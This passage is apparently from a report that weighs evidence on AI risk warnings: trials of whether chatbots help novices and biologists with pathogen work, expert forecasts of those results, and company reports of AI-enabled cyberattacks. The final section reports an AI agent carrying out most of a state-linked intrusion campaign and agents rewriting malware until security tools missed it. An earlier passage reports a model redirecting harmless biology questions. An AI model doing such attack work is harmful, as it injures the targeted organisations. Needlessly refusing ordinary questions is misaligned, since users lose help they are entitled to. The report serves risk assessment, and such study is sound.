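OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists among them had a version that answered dangerous questions instead of refusing them. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of a pathogen. Graders who did not know which people had used GPT-4 scored the answers for accuracy out of ten. GPT-4 raised the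 biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25.

OpenAI reported that these gains were not statistically significant, but critics objected to how it reached that conclusion. The study compared the groups on five measures and five tasks, separately for biologists and students. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 comparisons would produce about one false positive on average even if there were no real effect. To guard against this, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so 20 comparisons would lower it to 0.25%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy.

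The correction makes sense when a researcher searches dozens of results for a striking one, but total accuracy was an obvious measure from the start. OpenAI itself warned that such corrections guard against false alarms, whereas missing a real danger may be much worse. GPT-4 without refusals probably gave biologists a little help with written answers. Nobody can tell from this trial whether the biologists gained more than the students because they knew more biology or because their version of GPT-4 did not refuse.

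The scoring may also have hidden some of what people learned. Walsh noted that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, even if those were correct. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information people could find without AI. This reduces what the chatbot adds, and suggests that access to a laboratory and the skill to use it are bigger obstacles than information.

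### A pilot in the laboratory and tests at the computer

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether AI helps with practical skill. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, none of whom had done laboratory biology before, attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Three of the five people with OpenAI's model o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

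That gives an uplift of 3, but with groups of five, a gap at least this large in the model's favour would occur about a quarter of the time even if the model made no difference. After a second attempt, the totals were four in the model group and two in the internet group. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but its own counts add up to two. Supervisors also helped people who got stuck, which makes the figures harder to interpret.

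The pilot was more useful for the researchers' observations than for its results. In early runs, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The researchers also learned how much the choice of task matters, because AI has little room to help with a task that most people can do without it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in work done entirely at a computer. The 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, and most did a single programming task under one of the two conditions.

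Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. That is a large uplift, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio, which compares successes with failures and so comes out higher than the ratio of success rates.

On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI also did better than the experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison is a bit unfair to them. The exception to the general pattern was a set of virology problems for which every participant received the key research paper. Novices scored 53% on this set with AI and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have helped most with finding the right literature, which participants no longer had to do. Some models also refused to answer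 questions in this set.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a far larger laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

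The AI group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The participants had a stocked laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus they tried to produce was a safe one that cannot multiply by itself. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

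Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered its main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The table combines figures from their paper and Active Site's summary.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
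| RNA measurement (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but too few people succeeded for the difference to be meaningful. AI seems to have helped most with cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference met that standard, with 79.7% of the AI group succeeding against 62.5% of the other group. This comparison is a little weaker than the full one, because the people who dropped out may have differed between the groups. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

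Many people made progress without finishing a task. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group completed 21 of them at a higher rate than the control group. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning, for which the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials.

As the weeks went by, participants who had AI came to think that it helped them less, while those who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

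### Why the trial excludes a large effect but not a modest one

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, and recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. Only nine people in the whole trial succeeded, far fewer than expected, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

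The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Taken alone, the main measure is therefore very weak evidence on whether AI helped or hindered, since the interval includes both large decreases and large increases in success.

The other tasks are more informative, because dozens of people in each group succeeded at pipetting and cell culture. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows AI to help more with some tasks than others but assumes that the effects are related. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

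The interval includes 1, 1.5 and 2, so AI may have made no difference or may have helped a fair amount. A tripling is outside the interval and a tenfold increase is far outside it, so the trial excludes a large effect. This conclusion depends on the assumption that easy and hard tasks respond to AI in related ways. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that successes were rare, so it deserves less weight than a measure registered in advance.

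Even a modest effect could matter if enough people tried. The model's estimate for completing all three core tasks is a ratio of 1.32, which would turn 66 successes per 1,000 attempts into 87. But none of those successes would have produced a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project, and some tasks were easier than their real-world equivalents.

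### Why the benchmarks looked more alarming

These results surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had tried to predict them, partly because AI models had been doing so well on tests. The Virology Capabilities Test asks how to solve practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. In a commentary on the Active Site trial, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recalled that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 did better on the test than 94% of virologists, who were answering questions in their own specialties. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the scores as 43.8% for the best model and 22.1% for the virologists. Participants in the Active Site trial could use o3, but most of them failed.

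Zhang and colleagues used the same benchmark, and their results help to show where the advantage was lost. Their novices scored about 5% without AI and 28% with it, slightly above the experts. So a beginner with a chatbot can find good answers to questions that an expert has written. But in a laboratory, beginners first have to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it properly themselves, and they may not recognise a bad answer.

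Beginners also need skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. This would explain why they preferred YouTube. They may also have used the models badly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. But people who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so more practice with chatbots might not have helped much.

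Some researchers think such trials are too reassuring. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concludes from examples of chatbots' guidance that models could already lead motivated users to a biological weapon. Chan and colleagues describe a later analysis arguing that people exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill, and that the newest models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus.

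Accurate guidance is not enough by itself, because people in the Active Site trial still failed at tasks for which the models gave sound instructions. But the critics are right that time and motivation matter. The participants had 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study the subject at home, while a determined person might spend a year on it and use a better model.

### Whether to test experts instead

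Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to test. A complete beginner is unlikely to make a biological weapon with any amount of help, but a trained biologist might need help with only a few things. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training to gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. They think specialists would mostly gain speed and breadth. The METR researcher, who had worked on the Active Site trial, accepted that the trial covered only one type of threat. The researcher wanted others to start piloting trials with experts, though these are harder to run.

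Whether the objection succeeds depends on the warning. Soice and colleagues warned about people with little or no laboratory training, so novices are the right people to test. Amodei warned that AI would widen the range of people who could carry out an attack. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. A trial with these people would show whether AI makes them more dangerous, but not whether it adds to their number. The best test of Amodei's claim would use people just outside the group, such as biologists who have never worked on anything like a weapon.

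Anthropic ran trials with human participants before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Its system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, lists a trial on virology protocols and another on a catastrophic scenario. The participants had PhD-level training in biology but no expertise in weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the card.

In the virology trial, people with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors. *Section 2*, from the same set of summaries, reports averages of 6.6 for people with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for people with the still older Opus 4.5. Since the newer Opus model did worse, a difference of one error between models may well be chance. The gain over the internet looks much bigger. A wiki page called *Claude Mythos Preview* gives an average of 11.6 for people with only the internet, though a wiki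 is a weak source for the most important number in the trial. If that figure is right, people with Mythos Preview made over 60% fewer errors than people with only the internet.

Still, nobody produced a complete protocol. One critical error is enough to ruin an experiment, so going from twelve errors to four may not produce any more successes, though someone with four errors left is closer to fixing them. In the catastrophic scenario, graders found no plan that was both believable and much improved by the model. Anthropic also had specialists probe the model and rate its help on a scale up to 4. The median rating was 2 and nobody gave a 4, according to another unofficial summary.

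These results suggest that AI gives trained biologists substantial help with written protocols. However, they come from the company that makes the model, and they cover only written work, where the gains have always been largest. To match the Active Site trial, a study would have to test biologists in a laboratory.

### Safeguards added without proof

Anthropic had tightened its safeguards a year earlier, on weaker evidence. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was "unable to rule out" that the model could give novices serious help with biological weapons, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). It therefore applied AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections it had drawn up in advance. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks online. The company said it had no definitive evidence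 that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking precautions anyway.

The improvement in benchmark scores explains the timing. While models did worse than experts on biology tests, a company could cite the scores as evidence that its model was not dangerous. Once models overtook the experts, companies could no longer do this, and they had no equally quick test to use instead. A proper trial takes many weeks, but a company usually releases a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. The METR researcher noted that four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

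Anthropic ran a small trial of its own. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with a version of Claude without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that the trial showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers with such a trial.

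A company may have to add safeguards because it can't rule out a danger, even if it hasn't found one. Suppose it has promised stronger safeguards for any model that might double novices' success in the laboratory, and the only evidence is Active Site's interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and 2, which would mean doubled success, so the company can't say whether its model doubles success. Its own rule would require the safeguards, but it would be wrong to report this as an admission that the model was dangerous.

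The Active Site result does not show that the companies' 2025 decisions were mistaken, because the trial ended after both had acted and left open the possibility that had worried them. But a company may say it "cannot rule out" a danger simply because it has done too little testing, and a trial with ten people in each group can rule out almost nothing. The statement is informative only if the company specifies in advance which result would lead it to relax the safeguards.

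Such precautions also have a downside. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 redirected a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to an older model. A student asking about cell biology may get a worse answer because of a danger that nobody has demonstrated in a novice. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for protection against a pandemic, but it affects users every day.

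### Newer models and the Senate forecast

Anthropic's statements about its models became firmer during 2026. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for new ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is a claim about what the model can already do, and is much stronger than saying that a risk can't be ruled out. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later version, says that models at this level have enough knowledge of biology that people could misuse them to create dangerous weapons.

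Evidence from trials with people has not kept up with these claims. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by the outside group MCNAIR, urged Anthropic to run larger tests with human participants and to let independent assessors judge the risk. By December 2026, the models in the Active Site trial were more than a year old. Mythos Preview had by then scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*. But that test poorly predicted what novices could do in 2025, so the higher score alone does not show that they can now do much more.

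If the 2023 warning by Soice and colleagues was about the chatbots their students used, the evidence is against it. RAND and OpenAI found that chatbots of that generation gave at most a small benefit, and only on written tasks. The forecast by Gopal and colleagues that year, about future open-weight models, is unresolved.

The window for Amodei's forecast closed in July 2026. He was right that models would soon become much better at biology, but the available trials do not show that AI could fill in all the missing pieces by then. At the start of the window, novices in a well-equipped laboratory got no large benefit from the best models. The guardrails mentioned in his forecast can't explain this, because Active Site's participants used models without the usual filters. In 2026, biologists with Mythos Preview still could not produce a complete protocol.

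But Amodei spoke of a "substantial risk", which might not materialize. The strongest laboratory evidence also covers only the models available in the first weeks of the period he warned about, and Anthropic considered its later models considerably more dangerous. As of December 2026, both the written and the spoken testimony should be labeled "unresolved". If a trial with later models finds the large effect that Active Site did not, "premature" will be a better label.

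## Recorded forecasts: what experts expected and what happened

Nobody can score Amodei's "substantial risk", because it isn't clear whether he meant 10% or 60%. People also misremember warnings, as with the phrase "too dangerous to release", which OpenAI's announcement never applied to GPT-2. A probability recorded in advance avoids both problems and stops readers from saying they expected the result all along.

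Headlines also give a skewed sample of opinion. Reporters quoted Schmidt's "mess" and Etzioni's "tsunami" because the words were vivid, and they are unlikely to quote an expert who puts the same risk at 1%. The median answer to a survey question is a much better guide to a group's judgement. But someone filling in a survey has less at stake than a witness before a Senate committee, and may have thought about the number for only two minutes.

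### Epidemic risk and the virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes the first of two surveys on AI and biology. The institute questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The respondents estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 hypothetical situations in which AI had reached a given level of skill by early 2026.

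The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or about one such epidemic every 330 years at a steady rate. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median estimate rose to 1.5%, or one about every 67 years. The generalists gave similar answers.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median survey respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey.

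The experts' estimates now implied that the risk had grown fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. The original 0.3% made sense only if they had thought an early match unlikely, since a 20% chance of a match that brought a 1.5% risk would account for the whole 0.3%. Yet when the institute surveyed another group some months after o3's result, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the second survey asked different people about a slightly wider range of disasters. Still, if the test result had really raised experts' estimates fivefold, some of the increase should have been visible in the second survey.

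Perhaps many in the second group hadn't heard about o3, or perhaps the first group exaggerated the test's importance because the question drew their attention to it. Another answer from the first survey gives the second explanation some support. The experts also considered a situation in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. That would be far more alarming than a high test score, but the median estimate was 1.25%, slightly lower than the 1.5% for the test. Medians of separate questions can differ by chance, but the experts seem to have treated success on a written test as almost the same thing as practical ability.

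The experts were fairly optimistic about precautions. Their median forecast for the influenza scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards hard to get around and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### Predictions of the laboratory trial

The second survey asked people to predict the main result of the Active Site trial, in which novices tried to complete three core laboratory tasks with or without AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts). The table gives the median predictions and the gain and ratio they imply.

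| Group | Internet only | AI and internet | Implied gain from AI | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.33 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. The implied gains are differences between medians, so a typical individual may have expected a somewhat larger or smaller gain.

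A success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes among the 77 people with AI, but there were only four. If each person had a 27% chance of success, a result that low would occur about once in a million trials. Even the superforecasters, the most accurate group, clearly forecast too high a rate. Their 16% implied about 12 successes, and at that rate the probability of four or fewer is about 0.4%.

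The predictions for people without AI were much more accurate. The median of 12% implied nine successes among 76 people. Five succeeded, and chance alone would produce a shortfall of that size about one time in eleven. As a group, the forecasters had a reasonable idea of what beginners can do with a search engine, but were badly wrong about what they can do when they also have a chatbot.

The virologists overestimated both groups by a wide margin, perhaps because people who have kept cells alive for years forget how hard it was at first. But there were only 17 virologists, and none of the differences Parry and colleagues tested between groups of forecasters was significant at the usual 5% level. When they repeatedly resampled the answers, in more than 75% of the samples the superforecasters gave the lowest predictions, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, so that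 order is likely but not certain.

The ranking of the forecasters also depends on which quantity is scored. The virologists' predictions of the success rates were the worst of any group, but they imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.33, almost exactly the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the three core tasks with their statistical model. The virologists would therefore rank first on this measure, though probably by luck.

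The trial's designers were no more accurate than the forecasters, since both of the success rates they planned for were higher than the median forecasts. A planning assumption isn't quite a prediction, but they probably wouldn't have recruited so many people to look for an effect they thought implausible.

### How the forecasters changed their minds

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Their median estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This meant an outbreak, including one caused by a laboratory accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. By Parry and colleagues' own count, 26 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised them, although they write that most revised their estimates slightly downwards. Among the 15 people who had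 predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Such a small revision is sensible because some of the risk comes from state weapons programmes and careless laboratories, which don't depend on novices using chatbots. A trial that finds little benefit from AI should therefore remove only part of the risk. The forecasters' estimate for a positive result was consistent with this. They put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, so a fivefold uplift would only about double their estimate.

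The forecasters, who had expected far too much from AI in 2025, also predicted what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI group was a 7% success rate in 2026 and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about five successes, only one more than in 2025. Half of the forecasters gave answers between 6% and 7.5%, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect.

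That may be a mistake in the opposite direction. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One of the core tasks began with choosing the right materials from a list, which people could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly because the right materials were among those they requested. Many of them had also requested several others, and then used the wrong ones.

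By the new count, only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method. Twelve of them (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56. The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This calculation is optimistic, since people who chose the wrong materials may also have been worse at laboratory work.

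### Errors about capability and errors about use

The forecasts in the two surveys were wrong in opposite directions. Most experts expected AI to match virologists on a test more than five years later than it did, while the median forecaster's estimate of how often people using AI would succeed in a laboratory was five times too high. It was wrong to dismiss the danger in 2024 on the grounds that AI would not match virologists until the 2030s, and also wrong to treat o3's score in April 2025 as proof that a beginner with a chatbot could do a virologist's work.

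Whether the forecasters overestimated AI's practical help depends on how help is measured. The median forecasts implied that AI would add 15 percentage points to the success rate, which was far too high, since the trial's results are compatible with an increase of at most about 7 points. But the same forecasts implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong to think AI might double a small chance of success.

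METR (2026) and Zhang and colleagues both suggest that poor use of the models may explain part of the gap between results on the test and in the laboratory. If so, existing models could provide more practical help as people get more practice with them and developers build tools around them.

In their new count, Rodriguez and colleagues found that some of the failures that had looked like clumsy use were partly due to bad answers from the models. The virology test had measured skills at which the models were very good and left out some at which they were poor. Forecasters who relied on it were therefore wrong about capability too, because they assumed that a model that beat virologists on one test would be competent at related tasks.

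### Other forecasts of AI progress

Two surveys on one subject are weak evidence of a general pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute has a larger set of predictions from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the institute, reviews the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes became known. Four of them concerned AI's performance on difficult tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

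| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

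About one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen, but all four of these did. The same general improvement in language models lay behind all four, so the outcomes were not independent, and the record is closer to one large surprise than to four.

Similar surprises had happened before. In a 2021 contest run by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, professional forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they underestimated it again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and that experts were further off than the forecasters.

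In a more recent survey, by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. This suggests that experts again underestimated the pace of progress, though it doesn't refute their forecast, because a 60% chance by 2040 includes some chance of success in the first year.

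Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress, while AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

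*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75%. They were grading their own organisation's work, though the grade is not especially flattering. Expert panels and superforecasters tend to underestimate capability, but it would be a mistake to assume that the best-known warners do too and to move their predicted dates earlier.

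Panels do not always make this error. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks.

### Forecasts of what an intervention achieves

There is better evidence on the second error, because researchers have long asked people to predict the results of experiments. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. On average, the forecasters overestimated the treatments' effects. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found the same bias in behavioural scientists' predictions.

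The treatment in the Active Site trial was access to a chatbot, and the forecasters seem to have made an ordinary error in predicting its effect, which can be explained without appealing to fear of AI. People can usually picture how something could help more easily than they can picture the mundane obstacles, such as a participant who never asks the right question.

DellaVigna and Vivalt found that the average forecast overestimated the effects of treatments but was still a good guide to which treatments would have larger effects. They recommend shrinking forecasts to correct for the overestimate. Expertise in a field did not make people more accurate, and people who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate. These findings don't support trusting a warning more because the speaker is a specialist or sounds confident.

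Two of the tournament's questions, both about climate technology, offer a loose parallel to the AI forecasts. Domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide companies would capture directly from the air. Here too, forecasters expected too much of a technology that had to work outside a laboratory or a computer, though these two questions can't establish much about chatbots.

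Forecasters in the AI Futures Project's survey, however, underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue in 2025. Revenue measures use in the sense that customers are paying for the product. The tendency to expect too much therefore seems to concern how much a tool improves someone's results, and may not apply to how many people adopt it. Warnings about fraud or sexual deepfakes depend heavily on adoption.

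Superforecasters did best at predicting the trial's result but did worse than domain experts on the tournament's AI questions. A tendency to expect little change could explain both results, because it would lead forecasters to underestimate a technology that improves quickly and to do well when an experiment finds little effect. Over all 38 tournament questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change.

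### Why the risk estimates remain untested

Nobody has been able to score the forecasts that matter most, those of an AI-enabled catastrophe, and accuracy on easier questions is a poor substitute. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on existential risk. The evidence from biology is also slight, resting mainly on one benchmark and one trial. The two surveys had mostly different respondents, so they don't show that the same individuals underestimate capability and overestimate practical help.

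The forecasts behind the median also varied widely. In the first round of the 2026 study, a quarter of forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an expert estimate of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. It contrasts this with Amodei's figure of 25%, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

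EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied. But the analysis also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Good average accuracy across sport, politics and business would not guarantee a good estimate of a rare disaster.

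Ten years without a large human-caused epidemic would barely favour a yearly risk estimate of 0.3% over one of 1.5%, because the chance of such a decade is 97% under the lower estimate and 86% under the higher one. A single epidemic would be much stronger evidence, since it is five times as likely under the higher estimate, but investigators would still have to find out whether anyone had used AI to cause it.

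## Misuse reports and security tests: cyberattacks, weapons and planned violence

Cyberattacks happen every day, so warnings about them can be checked against evidence much sooner than warnings about epidemics. Much of that evidence comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned.

### A two-year forecast from January 2024

On 24 January 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security agency, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast of how much AI would help attackers over the next two years. Analysts rated the help that three classes of attacker, from rich states down to novice criminals and activists, would get at each stage of an attack. The forecast is easier to check than most warnings about AI because the analysts expressed odds in a fixed vocabulary, in which "almost certainly" means at least 95%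 and "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%.

The agency judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks by early 2026. It expected novices to gain the most, mainly by using AI to write convincing messages without the spelling mistakes that give many scams away. It expected AI to give attackers little or no help with moving through a network after a break-in, and considered more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. The forecast assumed no transformative breakthrough in AI.

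In February 2024 OpenAI, working with Microsoft, announced that it had closed the accounts of five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used its models to translate documents, look up companies and fix errors in code. OpenAI thought GPT-4 gave them only limited help beyond what ordinary tools offered, and Microsoft had seen no significant attacks involving the models it monitored.

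It is harder to say whether the central prediction came true. In its annual reviews, the NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, while the total number it handled barely changed, from 430 to 429. On this narrow measure, the impact of attacks grew but their volume did not. The agency had written that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI. But attacks can also get worse because criminals organise better or a large company neglects its security, so the increase, like rising fraud losses, is only weak evidence of AI's influence.

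The more modest predictions were more accurate. Criminals and spies adopted AI, as predicted, and the first well-known case of an AI agent carrying out most of an attack dates from 2025. It is unresolved whether AI increased the number of attacks in those two years.

### From assistant to operator

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyberattack campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Claude sometimes gave the attackers passwords that did not work, so they had to check its results.

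One dramatic case may not be typical. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

That rise is too large to be chance, but it doesn't measure harm. The score adds up the offender's profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact, so an account can score quite high without a known victim. Guru and colleagues also selected accounts with enough detail to classify, and acknowledged that better detection may explain some of the rise. If investigators learn to spot break-ins in progress, they will find more of them even if the number of break-ins stays the same.

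About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop malicious tools and other resources, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. The NCSC's 2024 judgement that AI would help little with this stage held up fairly well for most offenders. The espionage group was an exception. It used about as many different techniques as dozens of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk, but it got the maximum score of 100 because it had Claude carry out one stage after another on its own.

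By September 2026 that way of working had spread. Anthropic described several operations it had disrupted since December 2025, including one by a Russian speaker whose methods and targets suggested state espionage. That operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attackers stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, emptied mailboxes at two makers of drone parts, and took over 300,000 national identity records from an agency in North Africa. When security products detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected.

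Other cases involved people with far fewer resources:

- Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into one software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted roughly fifty organisations and found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month.
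- A lone French-speaking activist went after 42 political parties, media outlets and similar targets, and got inside at least 14. The activist then built a searchable database for looking up people affiliated with a political movement.

### Whether AI made a difference to these attacks

Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group of similar attackers without Claude, so readers have to guess what each attacker would have done anyway. Russian intelligence services ran large espionage campaigns long before chatbots existed, and ShinyHunters was already known for stealing data on a large scale. AI probably made both faster. A large effect is more plausible for the activist, who did alone what would previously have taken a team, although it is hard to know how capable this person was to begin with.

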